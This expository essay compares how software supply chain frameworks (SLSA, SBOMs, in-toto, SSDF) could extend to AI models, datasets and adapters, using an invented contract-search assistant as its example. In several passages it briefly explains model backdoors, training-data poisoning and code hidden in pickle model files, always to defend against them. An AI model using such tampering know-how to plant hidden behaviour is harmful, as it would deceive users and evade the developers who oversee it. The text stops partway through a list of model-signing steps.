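# Whether software and AI supply chain security should be assessed under one framework

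## What a supply chain is, in software and in AI, and what one framework could mean

The supply chain of a software system is all the parts, tools, services and suppliers it depends on, together with the steps that join them. Almost all developers write only some of a program's code and take the rest from other people, who did the same. An AI system is software that also contains models, which are files of numbers that a computer has learned from data. Its supply chain also includes those models and the datasets used to train them, which somebody collected, bought or copied from the web.

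Supply chain security is the work of finding out what these parts are, where they came from and whether anyone tampered with them on the way. Governments and companies have built frameworks for it, meaning agreed sets of terms, records, requirements and checks, mostly with ordinary code in mind. People now disagree about whether the same frameworks should cover models and datasets, partly because they disagree about how AI works and partly because "one framework" can mean several different things.

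### From source code to package

A developer writes source code and stores it in a repository, which keeps every earlier version. A build system turns the code into something a computer can run, usually fetching other people's code as well. The result is a package. The developer publishes it to a registry, a catalogue of packages that others can download by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Some of the people who download the package build their own packages on top of it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), points out that nearly every stage can go wrong. An attacker can slip changes into the code, the build system, the packages that the build fetches, or the place where the finished package is stored.

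A package keeps its name for years while the file behind it changes with each release, and the registry records which file the name currently points to. Whoever can update that record controls what everyone else installs. For this reason, SLSA's *Terminology*, the glossary of a framework for securing software builds, treats the package name as the main security boundary. The glossary also uses "artifact" for any fixed piece of data, such as a file or a disk image, which is useful because the term covers models too.

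A component is a separately identifiable part of a system, and a dependency is a component that another component needs in order to be built or to run. If a package that a developer chose brings in a second package that the developer did not choose, the second is a transitive dependency. Log4j, a Java logging library found in 2021 to have a severe flaw, was a transitive dependency as many as twelve layers down in some programs, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues.

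Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure how much of this software an AI system depends on. They picked 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for each job that such a system involves, and traced their dependencies through the ordinary package managers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The total is about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from dependencies for every line in the chosen projects. Probably no company runs exactly this stack, and the count leaves out the transitive dependencies of parts written in C and C++, so the figures give only a sense of scale. Still, an AI system evidently has a large ordinary software supply chain, even before its models are considered.

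### What AI adds

A model is a computation together with its weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts. Training software repeatedly runs examples from a dataset through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' comparison with software, training is the build, the finished model is the package, and the datasets, the training library and the code for the model's structure are the sources and dependencies. Developers then upload the model to a hub such as Hugging Face, which does for models roughly what PyPI does for Python code.

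Training a large model from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it. Most developers instead fine-tune someone else's base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. One cheap way to fine-tune leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small extra file, called an adapter, which alters the model's behaviour when the two run together. An adapter needs the exact version of the base model it was trained with. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that its behaviour is undefined on any other version, and that no package manager will detect the mismatch.

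Developers also make new models from existing ones by distilling them (training a small model to imitate a large one), merging several into one, or quantizing them (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory). Each operation produces a new artifact with one or more parents. A model's lineage is the chain of models and datasets from which it derives.

Other parts join the system only when it runs. One example is a retrieval index, which lets a model consult documents it was not trained on. Software cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The index stores these lists for quick searching. If someone replaces the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the search gets worse and no error message appears.

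A hosted model service is an even more unusual component because the customer never holds the file. The model runs on the provider's machines, the customer sends and receives text over the network, and the provider can change the model behind the service. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A business that had tuned its prompts and tests to the earlier behaviour could see a similar change in a task it cares about, even if it has no need to identify primes.

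### Code that people can read and weights that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the artifacts in an AI supply chain into symbolic and trained ones. A symbolic artifact, such as a training script, prompt template or configuration file, contains logic that a person or a program wrote, so an engineer can read it to learn what it will do. A trained artifact gets its behaviour from data, and nobody can determine that behaviour by reading its contents. Trained artifacts are mainly model weights, but they also include adapters and distilled, merged or quantized models.

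Software can be hard to inspect too. Much of it ships as compiled binaries, which can't be read directly either, and very few companies read the packages they install. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that a skilled person can reverse-engineer a binary if it matters enough, whereas one can only test a model by trying a small fraction of the possible inputs and observing the outputs. This makes a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, harder to detect in a model, where the trigger is spread over weights that look like all the others, than in a program, where it has to be somewhere in the logic.

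A single file can be both a trained model and an ordinary program, because some common formats for saving models, including Python's pickle format, can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Datasets fall somewhere between programs and trained models. Anyone can read a single row, but people may be unable to review a whole dataset with confidence, and even a careful reader could not tell how the rows will affect a model trained on them. Poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, depends on these limits on review.

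### A contract-search assistant

Suppose a company's developers build an assistant to answer staff questions about its contracts, such as which suppliers it can drop at thirty days' notice. An embedding model and its index find the relevant passages. An open-weight base model, whose maker has published the weights for download, then writes the answer using an adapter. The company fine-tuned the adapter on a dataset of contract questions bought from a data vendor. The hardest questions go to a hosted model service. About 200 Python packages connect these components, and most are transitive dependencies that nobody at the company picked.

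| Part | Supplier | What it needs or derives from | Can anyone read its behaviour off the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its maker, through a model hub | Training data that the maker may not have disclosed | No |
| Adapter | The company itself | That exact base model, and the bought dataset | No |
| Bought dataset | Data vendor | The vendor's own sources | The rows, yes; their effect on a model, no |
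| Embedding model | Its maker, through a model hub | Its own training data | No |
| Index | The company itself | That exact embedding model, and the contracts | The passages, yes; the numbers, no |
| About 200 packages | Many developers, through PyPI | One another | Yes, with enough time |
| Hosted model service | Service provider | Unknown to the company | The company has no file |

### Hashes, signatures and records of how a thing was made

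The company can use a hash to check that the base model on its server is the one the maker published. A hash function computes a short string, called a digest, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different one for all practical purposes. So the company computes the digest of its copy and compares it with the digest the maker published.

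An attacker who can swap the file on the hub may also be able to swap the published digest, so careful publishers sign the digest. To make a digital signature, the publisher combines the digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key made the signature and that the file has not changed since. According to *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, the signing framework Sigstore first hashes the content and then signs the digest. The procedure doesn't depend on what the file contains, so it works on model weights just as it does on a Python package, though a bigger file takes longer to hash.

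The company has learned little so far. The Australian government's cyber security centre, together with agencies of seven other countries, warns in its guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they do not reveal changes made before publication (ASD's ACSC, 2025). If an attacker poisoned the contract questions while they were still with the data vendor, the vendor's signature will still be valid.

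To see further back, the company needs a record. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. In SLSA, it takes the form of an attestation that identifies the build platform and the settings the user supplied. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a structured list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that an SBOM covers what is in an artifact, while signed provenance covers both what is in it and how it was made. Provenance for the company's adapter would cover the base model, the bought dataset, the training code and the machines that ran it. Such a record may be hard for an outsider to check, because repeating the training would not reliably produce the same weights.

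### Five things that "one framework" can mean

A proposal to put AI under the same security framework as the rest of the company's software might mean any of five things.

The mildest meaning of "one framework" is a shared vocabulary. Some differences in vocabulary are only differences in labels. An inventory that covers models and datasets is called an AIBOM, for AI bill of materials, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that it is sometimes called an "SBOM for AI". Other differences have consequences, such as whether the bought dataset counts as a dependency of the adapter. SLSA's glossary defines a dependency as an input to a build, so if training is a build, the dataset is a dependency. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a baseline that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in other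 countries, defines a dependency as a component that is necessary for another to operate. The adapter still works after the dataset is deleted, so under this definition the dataset is not a dependency. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance on SBOMs for AI (2026) is looser and also counts a component "largely derived" from another. That covers a fine-tuned model and its base and, read generously, a model and its data.

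Using one inventory format goes further. CISA names two widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both of which software can process automatically. The company could try to list its packages, models and dataset in one such file, along with the links between them. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the goal similarly, as a map of an AI system's components and their dependencies. But the company could also keep two files. The guidance from ASD's ACSC calls on organisations to require and maintain both an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documentation.

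A framework can also be a list of controls, which are things an organisation must do. Some controls, such as checking a signature before installing, apply as easily to the base model as to packages. Requiring a second person to review every change is harder to apply to training data. A colleague can review forty changed lines of code in an afternoon, but Chaudhuri and colleagues consider that reviewing training data after every transformation may be expensive or infeasible. Anyone who wants a single list therefore has to decide whether every item must apply to every kind of component, or whether some items may apply only to models.

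Others mean a single assessment, or a single certificate at the end of it. An assessor would examine the whole contract assistant once and give one verdict. ASD's ACSC leans this way for an organisation's own checks, and recommends assessing AI as part of a comprehensive supply chain assessment. A common inventory does not imply a single assessment, because a company could give the same list to separate software and AI assessors. For example, the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) finds that the G7's list overlaps with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems.

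The last possibility is a single responsible authority. In slides on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which was then awaiting adoption, Germany's federal cybersecurity office explained that a manufacturer need not publish its SBOM but must give it to the market surveillance authority on request (BSI, 2024). A single authority for software and AI would raise the questions of whether the same officials should also be able to request the adapter's training record, and whether they would know what to do with it.

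Someone can reasonably want some of these five without the others. The company's security engineer may want a single inventory, so that she has one place to search when a flawed package or a compromised model is reported. She may still want specialists to assess the adapter separately, because testing a model for backdoors takes different skills from auditing a build server. Her colleague in procurement may want each supplier to provide one certificate, but not care what format the suppliers use.

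Some of the five proposals are linked. A common inventory is of little use until people agree on what counts as a dependency, and an assessor needs some settled controls to assess against. But one assessment can draw on two lists of controls, and one authority can run two assessments, so accepting one proposal does not commit anyone to the others.

Most views in the debate fall near one of three positions. Supporters of one framework want the existing software frameworks to cover models and datasets too. They argue that AI is a type of software system, as two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, put it in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. Supporters of a separate framework start from the claim by Cesarano and Monperrus that the integrity mechanisms of traditional software "do not transfer to AI systems", and conclude that AI needs its own rules.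 Supporters of a common base with an AI layer want to follow the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's approach to inventories, which applies the general SBOM elements to AI systems and adds AI elements.

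## How software frameworks assess components, dependencies and provenance

All three positions start from the existing software frameworks, mainly SLSA for builds, SBOMs for inventories and the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) for how an organisation works. One of the 200 packages in the contract assistant, an invented package called clausecut, serves as an example of their use. It splits contracts into passages for the index.

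### Levels for builds and for source code

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) divides its requirements into tracks, each for one part of the supply chain, and divides each track into levels. The current version, 1.2, has a build track and a source track. The build track's levels run from L0, which means that a package meets no requirements, to L3.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
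|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The build platform generates provenance automatically, and the developer distributes it | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code | Anyone can forge the provenance |
| Build L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | An attack on the platform from inside a build, which may be easy |
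| Build L3 | The platform stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build | An attack by the people who run the platform |

A hosted platform is a service such as GitHub Actions, as opposed to somebody's own computer.

Two attacks show why L2 and L3 differ. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location users downloaded the software from. The attacker did not need to touch the build, so checking the file for signed provenance would have revealed that it did not come from the expected build. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and planted code that added malicious behaviour to each build. A platform compromised this way might also sign false provenance. SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made it harder for the SolarWinds intruders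 to forge provenance and remain on the platform.

The source track, new in version 1.2, covers what happens before the build. At L1, developers keep their code in a version control system. L2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite, with evidence of who made each change and when. At L3, the system also enforces the organisation's own rules, such as a rule that every change must pass certain tests. If the organisation switches a rule off, it can claim that rule only for revisions made after switching it back on. L4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, though an organisation may exempt a trusted robot.

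Neither track covers the quality of the code or the honesty of its authors. Clausecut could reach the highest level of both and still be badly written, or malicious if its two maintainers colluded.

### How in-toto records signed steps

A plain signature on the clausecut package does not show why somebody signed it. The signer might have built the package, tested it or merely approved it, and the user has to know in advance which of these a signature from that key means. The in-toto framework, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, avoids this problem by including the signature's meaning in the signed message.

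An in-toto attestation is a statement inside a signed envelope. The statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their digests, and a predicate, which can be any claim about those files, such as provenance, an SBOM or a test result. Since each statement includes its predicate type, a signer can use one key for every type.

Digests also link the steps. Suppose the source control system signs a statement about one revision of clausecut's code, and the build platform then signs a statement that lists the same revision, with the same digest, among the package's inputs. A program can match the two digests and trace the package back to the reviewed code. If somebody altered the code between review and build, the digests would not match.

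The in-toto framework leaves open what each step must record. SLSA specifies what must be recorded for builds and recommends in-toto as the format.

### What provenance contains and how a user checks it

The provenance of clausecut 2.3.1 is an in-toto attestation with the package file as its subject. Half of the predicate describes the inputs. It gives a build type, which identifies the template the build followed, and the external parameters, which are the values the developer supplied, such as the source repository and the release to build. It can also list the dependencies the build fetched, but SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete, even at L3. The other half describes the run. It names the build platform and may give the build's start and finish times.

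The company's security engineer prepares for checking by listing the build platforms she trusts, with their public keys and the highest level she is willing to credit to each. A platform may advertise L3 and get only L2 from her. After that, a program can check each package automatically:

1. The signature on the provenance belongs to a platform on her list.
2. The digest in the provenance matches the file she downloaded.
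3. The statement is of the type that SLSA defines for provenance.
4. Her list gives the build level that she credits to that platform.
5. The source repository, build type and external parameters are the ones she expects for clausecut.

The last check, whether the source repository is the expected one, is easy to underrate. An attacker can copy clausecut's public code, add a backdoor and build the result on the same reputable platform that the real developer uses. The provenance will be accurate and the signature valid. The only sign of the attack will be the name of the source repository, and the engineer will notice it only if she knows the correct name.

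A user who checks a package's provenance needs to know which values to expect. She can accept the values in the first version she sees and look into any later change, or the developer can publish the right values through a channel that an attacker cannot easily alter. SLSA recommends that the registry compare the provenance with the expected values when a developer uploads a package, because then everyone who installs the package benefits.

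SLSA makes it optional to repeat the process for each of clausecut's dependencies. A package's build level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so clausecut can be at L3 while everything it relies on is at L0. SLSA separates the levels so that projects don't have to wait for every dependency to reach L3, starting at the far end of the supply chain with the compiler used to build their compiler.

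SLSA's *Dependency Track*, a working draft, says that nobody can check dependencies recursively across most open-source software, because most projects don't publish the necessary attestations. It therefore sets requirements for the organisation that takes the dependencies in. At L1, the organisation records each third-party dependency it admits. At L2, its builds fetch all dependencies, including transitive ones, through one controlled route, which signs the records. At L3, it blocks every other route and keeps the signing key away from the packages, since some malicious packages steal credentials on installation. The draft requires the organisation to record its admission checks so that others can judge them, but does not judge their quality itself. A second draft track, described in SLSA's *Current activities*, would help detect tampering with the machines that run builds.

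### What an SBOM has to list

Provenance describes a build in fairly little detail, and SLSA does not require it to include each dependency's version or licence. An SBOM supplies that detail. The 2026 minimum elements for an SBOM, which CISA and its partners published on 29 July, replace the 2021 list and add ten fields. Of the 17 fields now listed, nine describe the SBOM itself and eight describe each component.

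The document fields identify the SBOM's author and carry the author's signature. They also give the SBOM's version and timestamp, and the names and versions of the data format and the tool that generated the file. The remaining field, the generation context, records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. The timing can change the contents, because a tool that reads source code has different data from one that analyses a finished binary.

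An entry for clausecut in the contract assistant's SBOM might look like this, with invented values:

| Component field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | clausecut |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Producer | The Clausecut Project |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/clausecut@2.3.1 |
| Hash algorithm | sha-256 |
| Hash value | 9f2c…41ab (shortened) |
| Licence | Unknown to the SBOM author |
| Dependency relationship | The contract assistant needs clausecut; clausecut needs pagefont 0.8 |

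The identifier uses a common format called Package-URL, which combines the registry, name and version into a key that software can look up in a database of known flaws. The dependency relationship lets a program assemble the entries into a graph of which components depend on which.

In 2021, an SBOM had to list only the top-level dependencies. The new coverage rule calls for every component in the software, including transitive dependencies at any depth, so pagefont needs its own entry. The SBOM's author may instead link to a separate SBOM for clausecut if the recipient can open it. The author may leave out files that are not code, but may include configuration files and others that matter for security.

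Under CISA and its partners' practical test for coverage, a company that does not find a flawed component in its SBOM should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect it. This test is demanding because an omission does more harm than an untidy entry. If the contract assistant's SBOM leaves out pagefont and someone finds a flaw in pagefont, the engineer will search the SBOM, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the assistant is unaffected.

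For the same reason, authors should always mark missing information as unknown or withheld rather than leave a field blank. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The author should also issue a new SBOM with every new version of the software, and a corrected one when an error is found.

All of this is guidance, and the agencies that wrote it state that it creates no new requirements. It does not provide a way to tell whether an SBOM is accurate. Accuracy and completeness are outside the document's scope, and the SBOM author's signature does not guarantee either. A recipient can run a binary analysis tool to look for components the author missed.

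### Organisational practices, and who vouches for them

The SSDF, from the US standards agency NIST, focuses more on organisations than on files. Few established software development methods cover security in detail, according to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025), so the agency compiled a core set of practices that developers can add to their own method. The practices fall into four groups: Prepare the Organization (PO), Protect the Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV).

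Each practice consists of tasks. The first practice, PO.1, is to know the security requirements for software development at all times, whether they come from the organisation's own policies or from outside sources such as laws. Its task PO.1.1 is to identify, document and maintain all the security requirements for the organisation's development infrastructure and processes. Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218* reproduces NIST's examples of how to carry out each task and its references to other standards. The contract assistant's developers might satisfy PO.1.1 with a written rule that everyone installs packages through one internal registry, plus a yearly review of the rule. Another company could satisfy it with quite different rules, so an assessor has to use judgement, unlike when checking a digest, which a program can do.

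NIST published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022, an edition for AI developers in July 2024, and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The draft adds a practice on continuous improvement (PO.6), with three tasks, and one on robust and reliable updates (PS.4), with four. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026 but still lists 1.1 as the final version.

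A self-attestation is a company's formal statement that it carries out certain tasks, and the company has an interest in describing its own practices favorably. The US government has a common self-attestation form, which covers a subset of the SSDF. Despite the similar name, an in-toto attestation is very different, because a build platform issues it about one particular file and a program can check it.

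A third-party assessment adds an examiner who has less at stake and can ask for evidence. For a build platform, SLSA suggests examining how the platform handles user-supplied values, how it separates one build from another, and what goes into its shared caches. The examiner should consider what a malicious contributor, maintainer or administrator could do. Because this is slow and expensive, SLSA is designed to keep it to a minimum. People assess a small number of platforms, and programs then check the many packages those platforms produce. SLSA does not require the examiner to be an outsider, however. In one of its examples, the people who build a small team's platform try to break into it every year and then certify it themselves.

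### Four assumptions

The machinery rests on four assumptions, and ordinary software does not fully satisfy any of them.

SLSA requires developers to follow a consistent build process, because otherwise nobody would know what the provenance of the next release should look like. It does not require reproducible builds, in which the same inputs always give a bit-for-bit identical file. Reproducible builds let independent platforms rebuild a package and compare the results, so users need not trust any single platform. But users of most software must still trust whoever ran the build, because some builds are hard to make reproducible, and a company with secret source code would have to show it to outsiders or pay for several independent build systems of its own.

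The engineer's checks on clausecut 2.3.1 remain useful because the same name and version will still mean the same file tomorrow. Software that a provider runs as an online service fits this model less well. CISA and its partners acknowledge that such services change so often that sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the customer, and they suggest that customers could fetch snapshots automatically.

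A package manager can resolve the contract assistant's dependency graph by following the dependencies that each package declares, but it can't find undeclared ones. If clausecut's developer pasted in forty lines from another project, those lines are effectively a dependency, and a flaw in the original may also be in the copy. The 2026 guidance suggests listing such code as a local version of the project it came from, but this works only if the developer remembers and admits copying it.

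An SBOM is most useful when someone reports a flaw in a component such as pagefont 0.8. An engineer looks up the identifier, finds every system that contains the package and installs a corrected version. Security advisories can save her some of this work by identifying products in which the flaw does no harm. This procedure works only if someone can identify the flawed component and the affected versions, and if a producer is willing to fix it. CISA and its partners admit that there is no universal way to identify software components, and ask SBOM authors to list every identifier they have.

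### Ten frameworks on one list of tasks

Nobody assesses software under a single framework today. In *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2025) review laws, standards and guidance on software security for critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They list twelve and find that most deal with particular stages of development or with general-purpose software, so they offer their own 80-question checklist.

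An earlier project tried to combine the frameworks instead. *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM) Version 1.0* (Williams, Migues and colleagues, 2024) merges the requirements of ten documents into one list of 73 tasks. Only two of the ten, the SSDF and SLSA, also appear on Dong and colleagues' list, which suggests how many frameworks there are. The ten also include a US executive order on cybersecurity, the government's self-attestation form, and OpenSSF Scorecard, a set of automated metrics for open-source projects. Williams and colleagues chose these ten because practitioners kept mentioning them in meetings, on blogs and on Slack, which makes the selection a reasonable guide to what people use but not evidence of what works.

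To make the mapping, the team checked whether each task in each framework meant the same as a task already on their list, whatever its wording. They recorded any match and otherwise added a new task. Some matches came from the frameworks themselves, since the SSDF, for example, already refers to other standards. The team judged the rest by reading the descriptions, then circulated the mappings for comment for six months. They also added one task that none of the ten documents contained, shutting down accounts, machines and keys properly when a system reaches the end of its life.

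The matches are looser than this procedure suggests, so it is safer to read a match as showing only that two tasks overlap. The list matches the SSDF's task PS.3.2 to two separate tasks, one for delivering provenance and one for delivering an SBOM. If both matches were exact, provenance and an SBOM would be the same thing, and SLSA's designers explain why they are not.

Even so, no single framework in the mapping covers more than 44 of the 73 tasks. The one that covers 44 is a NIST guide to managing supply chain risk, of which the team used only the portion tied to the executive order. The SSDF covers 42 tasks and SLSA covers six. Williams and colleagues conclude that the SSDF is not enough by itself because it is mainly for developers and security specialists, while managers and operations staff also have tasks to carry out.

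Each task in the combined list cites the original frameworks, so an assessor can evaluate an organisation once and report the result against the SSDF or any of the others. The assessor interviews staff with set questions, such as whether the build service generates provenance automatically or whether someone can alter it by hand. S3C2's web page for the project, *Proactive Software Supply Chain Risk Management Framework (P-SSCRM)*, has sample charts that compare one organisation with its peers on both the combined list and the SSDF. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) uses the list to measure which tasks software organisations have adopted, and *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) links the tasks to techniques that attackers are known to use.

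These assessments measure whether organisations carry out the tasks, not whether the tasks prevent attacks. Williams and colleagues call their framework descriptive, meaning that it records what organisations do without telling them what they should do. None of the organisations they surveyed carried out all 73 tasks. Most of the evidence has to come from people, because Scorecard's automated metrics can detect only nine of the tasks. The mapping also needs updating, because version 1.0 uses SLSA 1.0, which had no source track, and SSDF 1.1. Each time one of the ten documents changes, someone has to reread it and decide which tasks still match.

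## The case for one framework: AI is software

The claim that AI is software, and that models and datasets therefore belong in an SBOM, entered the debate through a short essay that Lai and Spring wrote for CISA in 2023. They complained that people discuss AI with a good deal of mysticism, and argued that an AI system is just software that processes data and makes predictions by statistical reasoning. They concluded that AI developers should start with the practices the security community already expects for other software, from design and testing to incident handling and retirement. They accepted that managing data differs from managing code, that some practices would need additions, and that problems specific to AI would remain even after developers had followed all of them.

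CISA still holds this view. In the July 2026 minimum elements for SBOMs, CISA and its 17 partner agencies repeat the words "Since AI is software", include AI software in the scope, and want any transparency effort to start with the same basic fields. They are more cautious than Lai and Spring about what those fields can capture. They add no fields for AI, but they write that AI systems may have components the minimum elements miss. They mention model cards and data cards, in which developers describe a model or a dataset, as a possible source of further information.

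The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, whose authors include CISA, agrees that AI is software but still wants an AI layer. The case for one framework therefore needs further arguments, and engineers at Google have supplied most of them.

### Google's stronger version

In October 2023, Google's open-source security team listed the questions a careful user asks about a package: who published it, what source code and dependencies went into it, and whether someone could have swapped it for another file after publication. The team then asked the same questions about a model, with training code in place of source code and datasets in place of dependencies. It described models as programs and proposed protecting them with SLSA and Sigstore. Six months later, Chaudhuri and colleagues made the same argument in Google's white paper, writing that there is "no need to reinvent the wheel".

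Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) brought the argument to machine learning researchers in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a paper at the ICML conference. They argue that attackers have already exploited some of the supply chain risks in openly available models, and that Sigstore can help model publishers much as it helps software publishers. Their slides for the paper show a diagram of eight threats to an open-source package next to the same diagram for a model. Three of the threats, such as "compromise source repo", have the same wording in both diagrams. The other five differ by only a word or two, so that "compromise package registry" becomes "compromise model hub". Machine learning researchers have already studied compromised dependencies at length, in the form of poisoned training data, and Meiklejohn and colleagues want them to study the other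 seven threats as well.

These works are not fully independent and are best read as one well-developed line of thought. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer, co-wrote the white paper and the ICML paper and helped write the main documents on model signing.

### Four arguments

A model runs inside ordinary software, which an attacker can target instead of the model. Someone who wants the contract assistant to overlook a termination clause could craft a document that misleads the model, which takes some skill. He could also exploit a known flaw in one of the 200 packages and rewrite the answers before the staff see them. Lai and Spring make this point about adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misclassify them. Compromising the underlying machine achieves the same result, so they consider AI-specific protections important mainly when the rest of the system is already secure.

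Some practitioners agree. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison et al., 2026) reports on a closed meeting in July 2025 with 12 participants from six US government agencies. Participants said that systems based on large language models are still software, and that anyone who analyses them as AI is missing most of the problem. The paper notes that participants had not said this at any earlier summit in the series. These are opinions, not a count of attacks. The argument also shows only that every AI system needs a software framework, so a supporter of separate rules for models can accept it and ask for both.

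A second argument is that software frameworks already work without inspecting the finished product. Nobody can look inside a model and rule out planted behaviour. Google's team compared that task to reverse-engineering an executable in search of malware, which few software users ever attempt. The engineer who checks clausecut looks at which platform built the package and from which repository, without reading the package itself. If models are even harder to read than binaries, knowing how they were made matters more.

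In *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025), a security adviser at Google Cloud, warns companies not to transfer their software risk models to AI unchanged, for three reasons: AI depends on data, models are opaque, and provenance is crucial for AI because of poisoning and tampering. The third reason unintentionally supports using one framework, since it is a reason to use an existing tool more heavily. However, a provenance record gives the engineer less assurance about how the adapter will behave than about how clausecut will, because clausecut's record leads back to code that a person can read, while the adapter's leads back to a dataset whose effect on the weights nobody can read.

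The practical argument is that the tools and the people already exist. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the software industry secured its supply chains late, often by adding protections to existing systems after attackers had found weaknesses, and they want AI developers to build in the same protections from the start. They also warn that security measures fail when developers won't use them. Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads with GPG, an older tool that requires each developer to protect a long-lived secret key, and few do so. Lai and Spring add that AI engineers have taken on too much technical debt, meaning shortcuts that will need fixing later, by avoiding practices that were already available. Waiting for a separate AI framework would give them another reason to delay the work. None of these authors measures how much money or time a shared framework would save.

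The remaining argument is that separate frameworks may leave gaps where code and models meet. A model release usually mixes weights with configuration files, templates and sometimes executable code. If one team assesses software and another assesses models under different rules, each may assume that the other has checked the template that wraps a user's question before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when developers sign only some of the files in a release, but fails when they sign all of them and users verify them all. Flaws can also pass from code to models. Google's team points out that when someone finds a bug in a training library, a company with good records can quickly identify the models it has to retrain. Those records have to connect package versions with models, which is easier if both are in one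 system. Two closely coordinated frameworks could also cover these gaps, so this argument counts more against poor coordination than against having two frameworks.

### Training as a build

If training counts as a build, the company's adapter can take the same place in SLSA's scheme as clausecut.

| Role | For the clausecut package | For the company's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Clausecut's code | The training script and its settings |
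| Dependencies | Other packages, such as pagefont, and the build tools | The base model, the bought dataset and the training library |
| Build platform | A hosted build service | The machines and software that ran the fine-tuning |
| Output | The package file | The adapter's weights |
| Place of publication | PyPI | A model hub or the company's own store |

The adapter's provenance would then have the same structure as clausecut's, with the digests of the base model and the dataset among the inputs. If the data vendor later admitted that somebody had poisoned the contract questions, the engineer could search her records for the dataset's digest and find every model the company had trained on it.

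Chaudhuri and colleagues also treat later operations, such as quantizing a model or cleaning a dataset, as builds, and would record them in the same way. Each step would get its own provenance document with a link to what came before.

Google's team concluded in 2023 that "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA", but conceded that SLSA needed more work, particularly on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. The team expected most of that work to benefit ordinary software as well. Chaudhuri and colleagues were less sure in April 2024, listing as an open question whether SLSA should gain extra fields for data. They also thought SLSA provenance could hold the supply chain information that others wanted to put in an AIBOM, and a model card could hold the rest, but said they might change their minds.

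SLSA levels are harder to reach for models than for packages. A developer can train a small model that needs no special chips on an existing build service, such as GitHub Actions, and get SLSA provenance from it. Large models need graphics processors or similar hardware for a long time, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that such training is difficult to isolate from everything outside it (sandbox). The higher levels require provenance that the developer can't control, so the industry would need shared training services that no developer using them can alter. Chaudhuri and colleagues were still exploring how to build these in 2024. As a fallback, they suggested collecting the logs of Google's storage systems that record what data each training job read, but warned that matching these logs to particular models is often hard.

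The analogy still holds, since many ordinary packages are also at L0 or L1. But most developers do not yet have the services they would need to treat training as a build in practice, though signing has advanced further.

### How developers sign a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that hosts SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that models and packages have different ingredients, but call the supply chain risks "mostly the same".

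The fullest account of the method is CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. With Sigstore, which the developers recommend as the default, signing and checking a model go as follows:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a model works on. To save time, it can hash many files at once and divide the largest into portions.
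2. The program lists the files and their digests in a manifest. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest, and writes it as an in-toto statement.
3. The developer, or the training job itself, proves its identity to Sigstore with a login token, of the kind that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
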